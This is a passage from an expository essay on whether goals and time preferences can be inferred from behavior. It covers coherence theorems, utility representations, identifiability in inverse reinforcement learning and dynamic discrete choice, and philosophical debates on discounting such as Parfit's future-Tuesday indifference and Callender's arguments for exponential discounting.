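The pressure Grace describes exists only if incoherence leaves the agent worse off. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that the theorems don't show that it does. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem establishes which preferences a utility function can represent, but it doesn't cover losses. Separate arguments are meant to show that violating the theorem's axioms leads to losses, and Thornley thinks those arguments fail for the axiom of completeness.

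Suppose a woman can't rank a job in Oslo against one in Rome, even if the Oslo job pays an extra $1,000 a year. She starts with the Oslo job at the higher salary, swaps it for the Rome job, and later swaps that for the Oslo job at the lower salary. Neither swap goes against her preferences, yet she has lost $1,000 a year. She can avoid this by never taking an option worse than one she has already turned down. Thornley shows that if her definite preferences are transitive and she can foresee the offers and her own later choices, this rule never requires her to act against a preference.

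No utility function over the three jobs represents her preferences, because Rome would have to be exactly as good as both Oslo jobs. Her policy does have a utility representation, consistent with Shah's claim that some utility function fits every agent. Her rule depends on what she has turned down, and Shah's utility function can depend on that too.

Shah thought Thornley's point about completeness was close to his own, since both deny that an agent must have the preferences the theorems assume. But he disputed the claim that there are no coherence theorems. He offered a short proof that if an agent puts a price on every swap and nobody can drain its money through a cycle of swaps, its preferences don't go in circles. Thornley replied that avoiding circular preferences still falls well short of maximizing expected utility.

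*Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, an April 2026 post, describes a problem even for agents with complete preferences. The statistician Leonard Savage's axioms yield both a utility function and the agent's probabilities. When there are infinitely many possible states of the world, these axioms can allow an event with positive probability to be made up of infinitely many pieces that each have zero probability.

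Suppose an event is divided into an infinite sequence of pieces, each with zero probability. One bet pays $100 whatever happens. Another pays $101 on the first piece, $100.50 on the second, $100.33 on the third and so on, and $100 outside the event. The second bet pays more throughout the event and never pays less. But the first n pieces together have zero probability, and everywhere else the bonus is less than 1/n dollars. The expected bonus is therefore less than 1/n dollars for every n, so it must be zero. If utility equals dollars over this range, the two bets have the same expected utility. *Savage Without Monotonicity*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, also shows that a bet and an improved version of it can have the same expected utility.

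This is a gap in the claim that coherent agents never settle for less than they could have, but it matters little for actual machines. It disappears if the bets have finitely many possible payoffs. It also disappears under the usual rule of countable additivity, which requires the probabilities of a countable set of disjoint events to add up to the probability of their union, provided the theory no longer covers every conceivable event.

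### Can simplicity restore the content?

Other critics accept Shah's construction but think it misses what people mean by a goal. Ronny Fernandez argued in 2019 that a system is goal-directed if the best way to predict it is to treat it as maximizing expected utility. This is often the best way to predict a chess program. Few people could work out its next move from the code, but a good player can guess it by asking which move would help it win.

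The utility description is a poor way to predict the twitching robot. A one-line program that repeatedly prints "twitch" predicts the robot just as well as one that models the whole world, scores every consequence and concludes that twitching is best. Fernandez therefore suggested that the length of the shortest successful program could separate real goals from trivial ones, and later researchers have tried to turn this idea into measurements.

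Shah replied that the best available model may reflect the observer's ignorance. Many people without technical training predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want something, but they needn't worry that the laptops will take over the world. This objection applies less to program length, which doesn't depend on how much the observer knows.

Vanessa Kosoy agrees that merely saying an agent maximizes some utility function is empty, and sees this as a reason to look for better assumptions, such as limits on which reward functions count. Shah accepts that the usual conclusions follow if we assume an agent cares about something simple, but he thinks this already assumes that the agent has a goal.

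A researcher who co-wrote the reward-modeling paper argued that physical limits force real agents to be somewhat simple. If an agent makes one of two observations at each step, a table of its actions over 100 steps needs more than 10³⁰ entries. Nobody could build Shah's agent with the random table, so real agents need shorter rules. But a random number generator connected to a motor follows a very short rule, so the argument doesn't rule out the twitching robot.

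### Three claims about utility

Someone who says that an agent maximizes a utility function may mean that such a function exists, that it predicts what the agent will do next, or that something inside the agent works like it. The table applies these claims to the twitching robot and to a typical chess program that searches ahead and scores positions.

| Claim | Twitching robot | Chess program |
|---|---|---|
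| Some utility function fits its behavior | True | True |
| A utility function predicts its behavior in new situations | No better than "it twitches" | True for legal chess moves |
| Something inside it works like a utility function | False | True of the scores it gives to positions |

Shah's construction proves that every policy maximizes some utility function, so saying this about an agent needs no further evidence. The claim that an agent maximizes a particular utility function does need a test. The discount weights 1, 2.5 and 1.5 only restated what one woman spent on food, but combined with logarithmic reward they also predicted what she would buy if the price doubled on the second day, and that prediction could be wrong. Shah's function can't fail such a test, because an observer has to know what the agent will do before working out which actions maximize the function.

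A prediction can also hold in one setting and fail in another. *Chess bots do not have goals*, a post from February 2026, points out that "trying to win" predicts a chess program's legal moves very well and little else. The program doesn't set traps for weaker opponents, look for more games to win, or object when its opponent cheats. The post counts something as a goal only if a simple description covers all the agent's behavior, and by that standard the program has none.

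A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, replied that chess programs do pursue goals but are safe because they have so few possible outputs that someone could check them all in advance. Both sides expect the same behavior from a chess program, so they disagree mainly about how far a prediction must reach before it counts as evidence of a goal.

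The second and third claims can also each be true without the other. If someone copied a chess program's moves into an enormous table, "trying to win" would predict the table's moves just as well as the program's, although nothing in the table compares outcomes. Dewey's rewritten agent does calculate utilities and choose the highest, but an observer can't use that to predict what it will do without first simulating the original agent.

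Agents that behave identically now can still behave differently later because of internal differences. Grace imagines two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The second couple will probably drive off once the argument is over. Similarly, the two women who spent $18, $10 and $5 behaved identically, although only one of them had kept to her plan.

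## Can goals and time preferences be recovered from behavior?

Suppose a man takes $10 today rather than $15 in a year. If his reward equals the number of dollars, this is optimal whenever 10 is more than 15γ, so his discount factor γ must be below 2/3. Now suppose instead that his reward from c dollars is c^0.1, so that extra money adds very little, and that his γ is 0.95. The $10 is then worth 10^0.1, or about 1.259, and the $15 is worth 0.95 × 15^0.1, or about 1.245. Taking the $10 is still optimal, although he is much more patient under these assumptions.

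An explanation that fits his choice is easy to find. Showing that only one explanation fits is harder, and economists call this *identification*. More choices of the same kind wouldn't help, because linear reward with a γ of about 0.60 (0.95¹⁰) always gives the same answers to them as the second description, as in the earlier example with the square root of dollars. A different kind of choice would distinguish the two. Suppose he spends money when he gets it, and he can take either $10 today or $5 today and $5 in a year. With linear reward and a γ of 0.60, the options are worth 10 and 8, so he takes the $10. With the second description, they are worth 1.26 and 2.29, so he takes the two payments.

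Either description can be used to predict more choices between single prizes, but the difference matters when circumstances change. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people change their decision rules when governments change policy, so a model that only summarizes past decisions can fail.

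### Working backward to a reward

Computer scientists call the task of inferring a reward function from behavior *inverse reinforcement learning*. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), its uses include modeling how people and animals behave and giving machines a reward to pursue. For example, engineers have inferred rewards from the behavior of expert drivers and used them to guide self-driving cars in places the experts never drove.

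Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who published early algorithms for inferring rewards from behavior in 2000, noted that a reward of zero everywhere explains any behavior. They proposed choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This produces a single answer, but the behavior provides no evidence that the margin is wide. For example, someone who slightly prefers tea to coffee and never makes a mistake orders the same drinks as someone who hates coffee.

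Later methods get more information from variation in people's choices. They assume that an agent in state s takes action a with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the value of the action, including discounted later rewards. If a woman has tea on 73 percent of mornings and coffee on 27 percent, tea is worth ln(73/27), or about 1, more to her than coffee. Her choices rule out a reward that is always zero, which would make her choose each drink half the time.

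### Two students with the same habits

How often an agent takes an action depends on the action's total value, so an observer who knows the frequency still can't tell how much of that value comes now and how much comes later. Suppose a student can either watch television in the evening, for a reward of 4, or study and take a test the next day. The table shows two possible sets of rewards.

| Student | Reward for studying | Reward for the test | Value of studying if γ = 0.9 | Value of studying if γ = 0.5 |
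|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes studying, wants to pass | −4 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Enjoys studying, ignores the result | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

If γ is 0.9, both students study on 73 percent of evenings, and an observer could watch them for years without learning which is which.

*Potential shaping*, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described in 1999, turns the first row into the second. We give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and add γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the reward for each move. Here, being ready for the test has a potential of 10 and every other state has a potential of 0. With a γ of 0.9, the reward for studying rises by 9 and the reward for taking the test falls by 10. These changes cancel once the later loss is discounted, as the extra terms did in Boldrin and Montrucchio's proof.

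Cao and colleagues prove that shaping accounts for all the ambiguity if the agent chooses with this kind of noise and the observer knows γ, the environment and the exact policy. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function v that assigns a value to each state. Exactly one reward function produces both:

R(s, a) = ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ·E[v(next state)]

where E is the expected value. The policy tells us nothing about v, so we can choose it freely. With ten states and five actions, there are 50 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 40 independent facts, because the five probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves ten free numbers, one for each state.

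They tested this on a randomly generated problem of that size with a γ of 0.95. Their program found rewards that reproduced the policy almost exactly but were wrong. More data could not have helped, because the program already had the exact policy.

Economists and computer scientists found this result separately, and *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) brings the two versions together. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to problems with continuous states and actions. It also allows for situations the agent has no chance of reaching, where the reward could be anything.

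### Predicting a more patient agent

If both students had a γ of 0.5, the first would study on only 5 percent of evenings, while the second would carry on as before. So even if we knew exactly how someone acts under one discount function, we might not be able to tell how they would act under another.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general and affects hyperbolic discounters too. They add the same kind of noise to their naïve and sophisticated agents. For each type, the policy determines the reward only up to a counterpart of potential shaping, so two rewards are indistinguishable if their action values differ by an amount that depends only on the state. The formula above converts one such reward into another under exponential discounting, but there is no simple formula for other schedules, and the conversion has to start at the end of the task and work backward.

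Skalse and Abate then consider an observer who wants to use the inferred reward with a different discount function. Suppose the two functions give different weights to the next step relative to the present. In any task that is sure to end, and in which some action affects the chance of reaching some later state, for every reward there is another that produces the same behavior under the first function but different behavior under the second. They show a weaker result for functions that agree at first and diverge later, such as the exponential and hyperbolic functions that both give the next step a weight of 0.8. For these, the problem arises in at least one task.

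This makes it harder to help people overcome impatience. Suppose a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 gives tomorrow a weight of 1/2 and usually watches television instead of studying. An app is meant to recommend what she would do with a γ of 0.9. Her behavior fits rewards of −4 for studying and 10 for the test, but rewards of 1 and 0 fit equally well, since both pairs make studying worth 1 to her. With a γ of 0.9, studying is worth 5 under the first pair and 1 under the second, so the app should recommend studying under the first and television under the second.

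The theorems show that the wrong reward fits the data, but that reward may still be implausible. If the app's designers know from other evidence that most students care about their results, they have a reason to favor the first explanation.

### Watching in more than one setting

Observing a second student with the same rewards and a different γ would let us determine those rewards. Let x be the reward for studying and y the reward for the test. If a student with a γ of 0.9 studies on 73 percent of evenings, then x + 0.9y = 5, and if one with a γ of 0.5 studies on 5 percent of evenings, then x + 0.5y = 1. Solving the two equations gives y = 10 and x = −4.

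Cao and colleagues prove that two agents with the same reward and different known discount factors are enough to recover the reward, up to an added constant, if their actions have sufficiently varied effects. When the researchers gave their program a second policy, with a discount factor of 0.25, it consistently recovered the true reward, with errors about a tenth as large as with one policy.

Changing one person's circumstances is often easier than finding two people who are known to have the same goals and differ only in patience. If the school cancels the test, the student who dislikes studying will stop, and the one who enjoys it will continue. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that if an observer can put an agent in any environment, the number of environments needed to infer its rewards grows only with the logarithm of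 the number of states. The observer still can't detect a constant added to every reward or a change of scale, but neither affects which policy is optimal.

A deadline can also help. On the last day the agent has no future to consider, so its choices show how immediate rewards compare. Its earlier choices then show how much it cares about where it will be later. Cao and colleagues prove that this can identify the reward from a single agent's behavior, as long as the reward doesn't depend on the date, the observer knows what the agent gets at the end, and the agent can follow enough different paths.

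### When the discount factor is unknown

Economists call almost the same model *dynamic discrete choice*, and they often want to estimate γ as well. John Rust (1994) and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002) showed that choices alone don't reveal γ. In the example with the first student, suppose we know that passing the test is worth 10. Any γ then fits her behavior if we set the reward for studying to 5 − 10γ. She may hate studying and care about tomorrow, or enjoy it and care only about tonight.

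Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, note that researchers usually deal with this by assuming a plausible discount factor, such as 0.95. They study an alternative called an *exclusion restriction*, in which the economist finds two situations where an action has the same immediate reward but different later consequences. If the person acts differently in the two situations, she must care about the future.

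One of their examples comes from Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people. In the data, patients paid 25 percent of their drug costs while their total for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and then 100 percent until it reached $5,726. A prescription cost a patient the same whether her total was $1,500 or $2,400, but at $2,400 she was closer to paying full price. A patient who ignored the future would fill it equally often at either total, while one who looked ahead might cut back as she neared $2,510.

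Abbring and Daljord show that several values of γ may be consistent with such a comparison, although many economists had thought it determined γ. In one of their examples, a person chooses an option 50 percent of the time in one situation and 49 percent in another, and discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit. The small gap could mean that she cares little about a large difference in her prospects, or that she cares a lot about a small one. The economist can't measure that difference first, because its estimated size depends on γ. Setting aside values very close to 1, the restriction leaves only a finite number of possibilities, and in some problems, such as deciding when to stop an activity, it leaves just one. The data can also contradict the restriction, so the model is testable.

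These results assume the economist knows the exact statistical form of the noise in people's choices. Abbring and Daljord cite work by Andriy Norets and Xun Tang showing that, without restrictions on that form, every discount factor between 0 and 1 can again fit the choices. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) instead gets information about γ from what economic theory implies about the shape of the payoff function.

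Present bias is even harder to measure. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) study sophisticated agents with quasi-hyperbolic weights of 1, βγ, βγ² and so on. If the economist sets the reward for one option to zero, exactly one set of rewards fits the choices for any β and γ. Two exclusion restrictions narrow the possible pairs of β and γ to a finite number. But in practice, data determine the product βγ much more precisely than β or γ separately. A β of 0.7 with a γ of 0.95 gives the next period a weight of 0.665, and so does a β of 0.95 with a γ of 0.7. The first person is strongly drawn to the present but patient about everything after it, while the second is impatient throughout. The authors suggest looking directly for preference reversals, or for people who willingly restrict their own later choices.

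### Impatience or doubt?

An observer can also mistake what someone believes for what she wants. In discussing the pitfalls of inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone walking to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes she knew this will conclude that she wanted a walk. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people travel, warns that an inferred reward can reflect beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out.

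Doubt can even produce hyperbolic discounting in someone who isn't impatient at all. Suppose a woman thinks that a promised reward faces a constant risk h of falling through, so its chance of surviving until time t is e^(−ht). If she knew h, she would act like an exponential discounter. But she doesn't know h, and her beliefs about it follow an exponential distribution with mean k, which has density (1/k)·e^(−h/k). The chance she gives the promise of surviving until t is the average over all values of h:

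∫ (1/k)·e^(−h/k)·e^(−ht) dh = (1/k) / (1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt)

where the integral runs from 0 to infinity. This is exactly the hyperbolic discount function. It falls quickly at first because, if the risk is high, the promise will probably fail early. A promise that lasts is probably one with a low risk, so further delay matters less. Peter Sozou published this explanation of hyperbolic discounting in 1998.

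With a k of 1 per week, she would give the survey answers described earlier, including a preference for $20 now over $50 in three weeks. Someone could test whether doubt was the reason by guaranteeing the later payment. The guarantee would change her mind, but not the mind of someone who is simply impatient.

A researcher could also see the difference by waiting. If she is promised a choice between $20 in three years and $50 three weeks after that, and the promise still stands after three years, she will have learned that the risk is low. Her k falls over time like that of Drouhin's consistent agent, so she will wait for the $50, whereas a hyperbolic discounter with a fixed k would take the $20. But the researcher might miss this if each new offer came from a different stranger, because she would have to start learning about the risk again.

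### What if the agent makes mistakes?

So far we have assumed that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into actions, apart from the discounting. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's biases and errors. An observer who sees only the policy has to infer both the reward function and the planner, and any reward function fits the policy when paired with a suitable planner.

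Three pairs fit every policy, however sensible or strange.

| Planner | Reward | What the person wants, on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the same policy whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for what she does, 0 for anything else | Exactly what she does |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what she does, 0 for anything else | Anything but what she does |

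The planner in the second row is completely impatient, with a γ of 0, and its reward is the one in Shah's construction. Observing the person in more environments doesn't rule out any of these pairs, because each can account for her behavior there too.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, measured by program length, as Fernandez proposes, does not solve the problem. A program that contains the correct planner and reward can compute the person's policy by applying the planner to the reward. A few more lines then turn the policy into any of the three pairs above, so in any reasonable programming language each of these pairs is at most slightly longer than the correct one. Reversing the sign of the reward, and having the planner reverse it back, also adds very little length. Simplicity therefore barely distinguishes a woman who wants to be healthy and plans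 fairly well from one who wants to be ill and plans terribly.

Armstrong and Mindermann also think that the correct explanation of a human is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. It has to specify the strength of every bias, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also depends on judgments about what is rational, which vary between cultures and even within one person. They present this as a conjecture and support it with informal arguments.

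The conjecture matters because the rest of the argument shows only that some wrong explanations are about as simple as the correct one. For a chess program that searches for winning moves, the shortest description of its policy may well be "search for winning moves". The degenerate pairs would then need a few extra lines, so the correct explanation would be slightly simpler. For humans, a wrong explanation would be simpler than the correct one only if their behavior has a shorter description that doesn't separate what they want from how they plan.

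Daniel Kokotajlo replied in 2019 that the argument proves too much. Physicists explain what they observe by combining laws of nature with initial conditions, and similar reasoning would suggest that they can't use simplicity to decide how to divide the two. The comparison has a weakness, though, because two divisions that always yield the same predictions are equally useful to a physicist, while a machine designed to help someone would do opposite things depending on whether it inferred that she wants health or illness.

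Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and when others are making mistakes, and their judgments often agree, so they must share some assumptions beyond simplicity. Researchers could try to build these assumptions into machines.

### Modeling the mistakes

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote some of these assumptions into a program. The program models agents that may have false beliefs, make noisy choices, and discount hyperbolically in a naïve or sophisticated way. From a few observed choices, it calculates the probability of each combination of preferences, beliefs and biases.

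Their agents walk around a small town looking for lunch. One takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, comes to a donut shop on the way and eats there instead. Another takes a longer route that avoids the shop and eats at the café. If both know the town, the first may be a naïve agent who prefers the café but gives in to temptation, and the second a sophisticated agent who foresees the temptation.

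The researchers compared the program's conclusions with people's in three experiments. In the first, 120 people learned that the agent knew the town and had eaten at the café before. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. In the second, 71 people were told neither fact and wrote their own explanations. They more often mentioned false beliefs, such as not knowing that a noodle shop was closed, or ordinary preferences, such as liking one donut shop more than another. The program and the participants agreed on the three leading types of explanation for each route.

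In the third experiment, an agent ate donuts on two occasions and went to the café once, by the longer route. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A version that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred donuts and treated the café trip as noise. Of 50 participants, 27 (54 percent) thought the agent preferred the café, which is too close to half to show that people generally infer preferences the way the program does. The experiments measure agreement with human judgment, and people may be wrong about what someone wants.

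Steinhardt and Evans show how much inferences about a person's goals can depend on the choice of model. In their example, Alice has nine days to write a paper and writes it on the last one. A rational agent in their model would write it on the first day or never, so after six days of waiting, a program that assumes rationality apart from random noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she writes it, the program treats all her behavior as noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns to roughly where it began. A program that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

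A program can predict someone's behavior well without identifying their goals. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. A program that models her as enjoying boring tasks will be right 99 percent of the time. One that correctly identifies her goal but mispredicts slightly more than 1 percent of her actions will be less accurate.

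## Does rationality rule out arbitrary time preferences?

Given Armstrong and Mindermann's result, an observer needs some assumption besides simplicity. One candidate is that people are roughly rational and that some time preferences are irrational. If rationality excluded weights like 1, 2.5 and 1.5, an observer could dismiss them before collecting any evidence. Philosophers have mostly discussed this with examples about pain rather than money, because money can earn interest, so even a patient person has a reason to want it sooner.

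### A man who ignores Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagined a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays but cares equally about the rest of his future. He would rather have a very painful operation next Tuesday than a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that the days of the week are only a convention.

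On a calendar schedule starting on a Monday, his weights might be 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and so on. If the operation causes him 10 units of pain on Tuesday or 1 on Wednesday, the weighted amounts are 0 and 1, so he chooses Tuesday. His weights are the same when Tuesday comes, so he never regrets the plan. Unlike Shah's utility function, the schedule also isn't empty, because it predicts that he will book his painful dental appointments for Tuesdays and won't pay anything for an anesthetic.

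These weights fit only a variant of Parfit's man who is indifferent to Tuesday's pain even on Tuesday. The original man cares about pain in the normal way during a Tuesday, so no set of weights on calendar dates describes him. On Monday he might pay $10 to move his operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, and on Tuesday morning another $10 to move it back. The variant would pay only the first $10 and have the operation on Tuesday.

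Parfit thought the preference irrational even though it involves no false belief. Someone could have a good reason to choose the worse of two pains, such as doing penance or becoming tougher. Tastes, such as liking cold showers, need no reason. But the fact that agony will come on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it. Parfit said the same of a man who cares half as much about anything more than a year away, and so prefers three weeks of pain in 13 months to two weeks in 11 months. Both men draw an arbitrary line based only on when something happens.

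This objection counts against the bounded horizon in the first section's table, where the weight drops from 1 to 0. It has less force against exponential and hyperbolic schedules, which fall gradually. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit allowed that it might be defensible to care less about a pain the further off it is. But in *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), he said that distance in time is no reason to postpone a pain, and that indifference to Tuesdays is just "more obviously arbitrary".

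The philosopher Sharon Street defended the man in a 2009 paper, "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference". Her general view is that value depends on people's attitudes, and Hopster (2017) develops it further in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*. If this view is right, a man whose attitudes all fit together makes no mistake by ignoring Tuesdays.

Street also argued that the man seems less irrational when we imagine him in detail. A blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), describes her version of him, called Indy. Perhaps because of an odd evolutionary history, Indy feels detached from pain every Tuesday, as a Buddhist monk might on hot coals. Tuesday pain doesn't bother him before, during or after, so he may as well have his operation then.

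The post objects that Indy isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays. In a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell when it was Tuesday because pain would stop bothering him. In terms of rewards and weights, Indy gives every day full weight, but pain has almost no effect on his reward on Tuesdays. A man who is indifferent to Tuesdays as such would book the same appointments as Indy, but he would suffer normally on Tuesdays and give that suffering no weight.

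To separate them, the post describes a machine that can cause either intense suffering on a Tuesday, in someone fooled into thinking it is Wednesday, or moderate suffering on a real Wednesday. If Indy picks the Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, and if he picks the Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man. This weakens Street's example, but her main point survives. A man who picks the Tuesday still contradicts none of his other preferences, so calling him irrational requires a standard beyond coherence.

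### Neutrality or taste?

One such standard, *temporal neutrality*, requires people to care equally about all parts of their lives. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that my feelings next year should matter to me as much as my feelings in the next minute, provided I could be equally sure of them. Neutrality still allows people to discount a later reward because it is uncertain or because they expect to enjoy it less when they are older. Once the rewards and probabilities reflect these differences, every weight d(t) should be 1.

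Ramsey blamed discounting on a "weakness of imagination". He was asking how much a nation should save, where impatience harms some people who are not yet born. Sidgwick's claim is more demanding in one respect, since it applies even to someone whose impatience harms nobody else.

The best argument for neutrality is that a pain next year will hurt as much as the same pain today. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, accepts this argument but points out that a purely self-interested person can't use it, because another person's pain also hurts as much as one's own. If a self-interested person may discount a pain because someone else will feel it, an impatient person can ask why he may not discount a pain because he will feel it later. To answer him, the self-interested person would have to show that the difference between people matters in a way that the difference between times doesn't.

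Parfit also describes a patient who wakes up in a hospital with no memory of the previous day. Either he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday, or he will have one hour of it later today. Most people in his place would hope they had already had the ten hours. If it is rational to care less about a pain because it is over, it is harder to insist that timing can never matter.

Some neutralists reply that this preference is irrational too, and by 1995 Parfit doubted that anyone could justify it. It may also be less common than Parfit assumed. The philosopher Craig Callender cites a 2020 study in which it was weaker than philosophers often suppose, and *Pure and Impure Time Preferences* draws on evidence that people differ a good deal in their attitudes to the past. *Why Future-Bias Isn’t Rationally Evaluable* argues that the preference is neither rational nor irrational.

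Saad rejects neutrality for a different reason. On the growing block theory of time, the past and present exist but the future doesn't yet. Saad argues that anyone who gives this theory even a small chance of being true should, other things equal, want good events to happen earlier and bad ones later. This would give people a reason to care about timing as such, which Parfit thought they lacked.

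Those who see time preference as a taste usually follow David Hume, who wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer one's own lesser good to one's greater. Rosemary Lowry and Martin Peterson argue more modestly that some arbitrary preferences are harmless. Suppose a woman can go to the opera this month or next, with everything else equal, and for no reason feels like going this month. She hardly needs a reason to choose it.

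The opera case doesn't show much about discounting, because if she weights both months equally, both are optimal and she can pick either. She discounts only if she would give up something, such as a better seat, to go sooner. Hume's followers would see nothing wrong with that either, just as they see nothing wrong with liking cold showers. Parfit thinks the comparison fails because a taste for cold showers is a response to how they feel, while impatience is a preference about when feelings occur. The dispute is largely about whether preferences about timing need reasons.

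### From reversals to exponential discounting

Most economists treat impatience as a taste and ask only that people be consistent. Because Strotz's theorem links preference reversals to non-exponential discounting, many regard exponential discounting as the rational standard. In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* (2021), Callender sets out the best argument he can find for this view and then rejects it.

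The argument assumes that a person's plans shouldn't change just because time has passed, since other people could exploit the changes, and that her preferences shouldn't depend on the calendar date, since that would be arbitrary. By Halevy's theorem, someone who meets both conditions has stationary preferences. If she also satisfies a few standard axioms, she discounts exponentially.

The threat of exploitation rules out fewer time preferences than economists often suggest. A man who always gives Tuesdays a weight of zero never changes his mind, so nobody can exploit him by waiting for him to do so. The same is true of anyone else with a calendar schedule, so only the premise about arbitrariness excludes them. Even together, the two premises allow a γ of 0.01, like that of the farmer whose stock of seed varied chaotically. As Callender points out, an exponential discounter can spend a fortune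 in one wild weekend and regret it on Monday.

Callender also doubts that being open to exploitation makes someone irrational. Suppose a woman's delay weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.24. She isn't an exponential discounter, because the last weight would then be 0.25. But in a choice between a prize in one period and a larger one in two, she changes her mind only if the smaller prize is worth between 48 and 50 percent of the larger. To profit from this, a trader would have to know her weights and make her exactly the right offers, and she could reasonably expect never to meet such a trader.

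People often have good reasons to change their plans, too. In a study in rural Nigeria by Wendy Janssens and colleagues, 43.4 percent of participants were inconsistent when choosing between sooner and later payments on two occasions. About half of the inconsistent participants had stationary preferences, and they tended to be short of cash after an unexpected fall in income. A defender of exponential discounting can say that these people had learned something new, so the standard didn't apply to them. Callender replies that people are always learning, aging and changing their tastes. The standard suits someone who sets an alarm at night and has to get up in the morning, but he suspects that few decisions are so simple.

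He similarly argues that someone who cares less about the year 2080 because she expects to be dead by then isn't being arbitrary. We could ask how she would discount if she didn't age and had no expected lifespan, but she might not recognize that person's preferences as her own.

In *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, Greene agrees with Callender that if discounting is rationally permissible at all, so is non-exponential discounting. But Greene thinks neutralists can reject both, since their standard is not to discount.

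Callender has since offered a new argument for exponential discounting in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting* (2023). It replaces the threat of exploitation with a second form of neutrality. He requires that a person's preferences depend neither on her own position in time nor on the position of events on the calendar. The table shows what follows from each requirement, and from a stricter one he discusses in a draft, *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*.

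| What should make no difference | Example of what this excludes | Schedules that remain |
|---|---|---|
| When the person decides | Giving up a plan as a reward gets close | Calendar schedules |
| The calendar date, if all the waits are the same | Ignoring Tuesdays | Delay schedules |
| When she decides and the calendar date | Hyperbolic discounting | Exponential schedules with any γ |
| How long she has to wait | All discounting | Equal weights only |

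Callender thinks economists can't reach the conclusion in the last row if they also hold that no single preference can be criticized and that only inconsistent sets of preferences are irrational. Someone who always discounts by half for each week of delay cares about waiting, but her preferences are consistent.

The second row seems to rule out the preference of Strotz's champagne buyer, who wants the bottle on his birthday. Callender likes Katie Steele's solution, which treats birthday champagne as a different good from ordinary champagne. The date then affects the buyer's reward, so his weights needn't vary with the date. But the man who ignores Tuesdays could likewise say that Tuesday pain is different from ordinary pain.

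### When are two outcomes the same?

"Can a Humean Be Moderate?", a 1993 paper by the philosopher John Broome, shows how general this problem is. A moderate Humean believes that people may prefer anything they like as long as their preferences are consistent. Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to climbing in the Alps, and climbing in the Alps to staying at home.

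Maurice can explain his seemingly circular preferences by saying that staying at home is cowardly if he could have gone climbing, but fine if he could only have gone to Rome. He then has four outcomes, which he can rank from best to worst without a circle: staying at home instead of going to Rome, going to Rome, climbing, and staying at home instead of climbing. This ranking commits him to preferring one way of staying at home to the other. No choice can test that preference, because offering him both would change what he was turning down.

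Anyone can break any circle in this way, so consistency rules out nothing unless we limit how finely people may distinguish outcomes. Broome sets this limit with "rational requirements of indifference". If a difference between two outcomes can't justify preferring one of them, a rational person must be indifferent between them, and they count as the same outcome. For example, cowardice might justify a preference, but the color of the travel brochure wouldn't.

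The same applies to dates. An agent in an earlier section planned to wait for $100 but took $82 when the time came. It reversed its preference only if $82 arranged a day ahead is the same outcome as $82 taken on the spot. If those are different outcomes, it may always have liked taking money on the spot. Callender similarly objects to a proposal to apply exponential discounting only to people's "ultimate" preferences, because a theorist can redescribe any behavior as exponential discounting at that level.

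Each row of the table above is therefore a requirement of indifference. An economist who calls reversals irrational but holds that tastes are beyond criticism has accepted the first row, which rules out a taste for receiving money immediately. The economist then can't use that principle to dismiss a requirement to care about Tuesdays as much as other days.

A moderate Humean could instead let each person decide which differences between outcomes matter to her. That person could then check her own preferences for consistency. But an observer who sees only her choices couldn't check them, because the choices don't reveal which outcomes she regards as the same.

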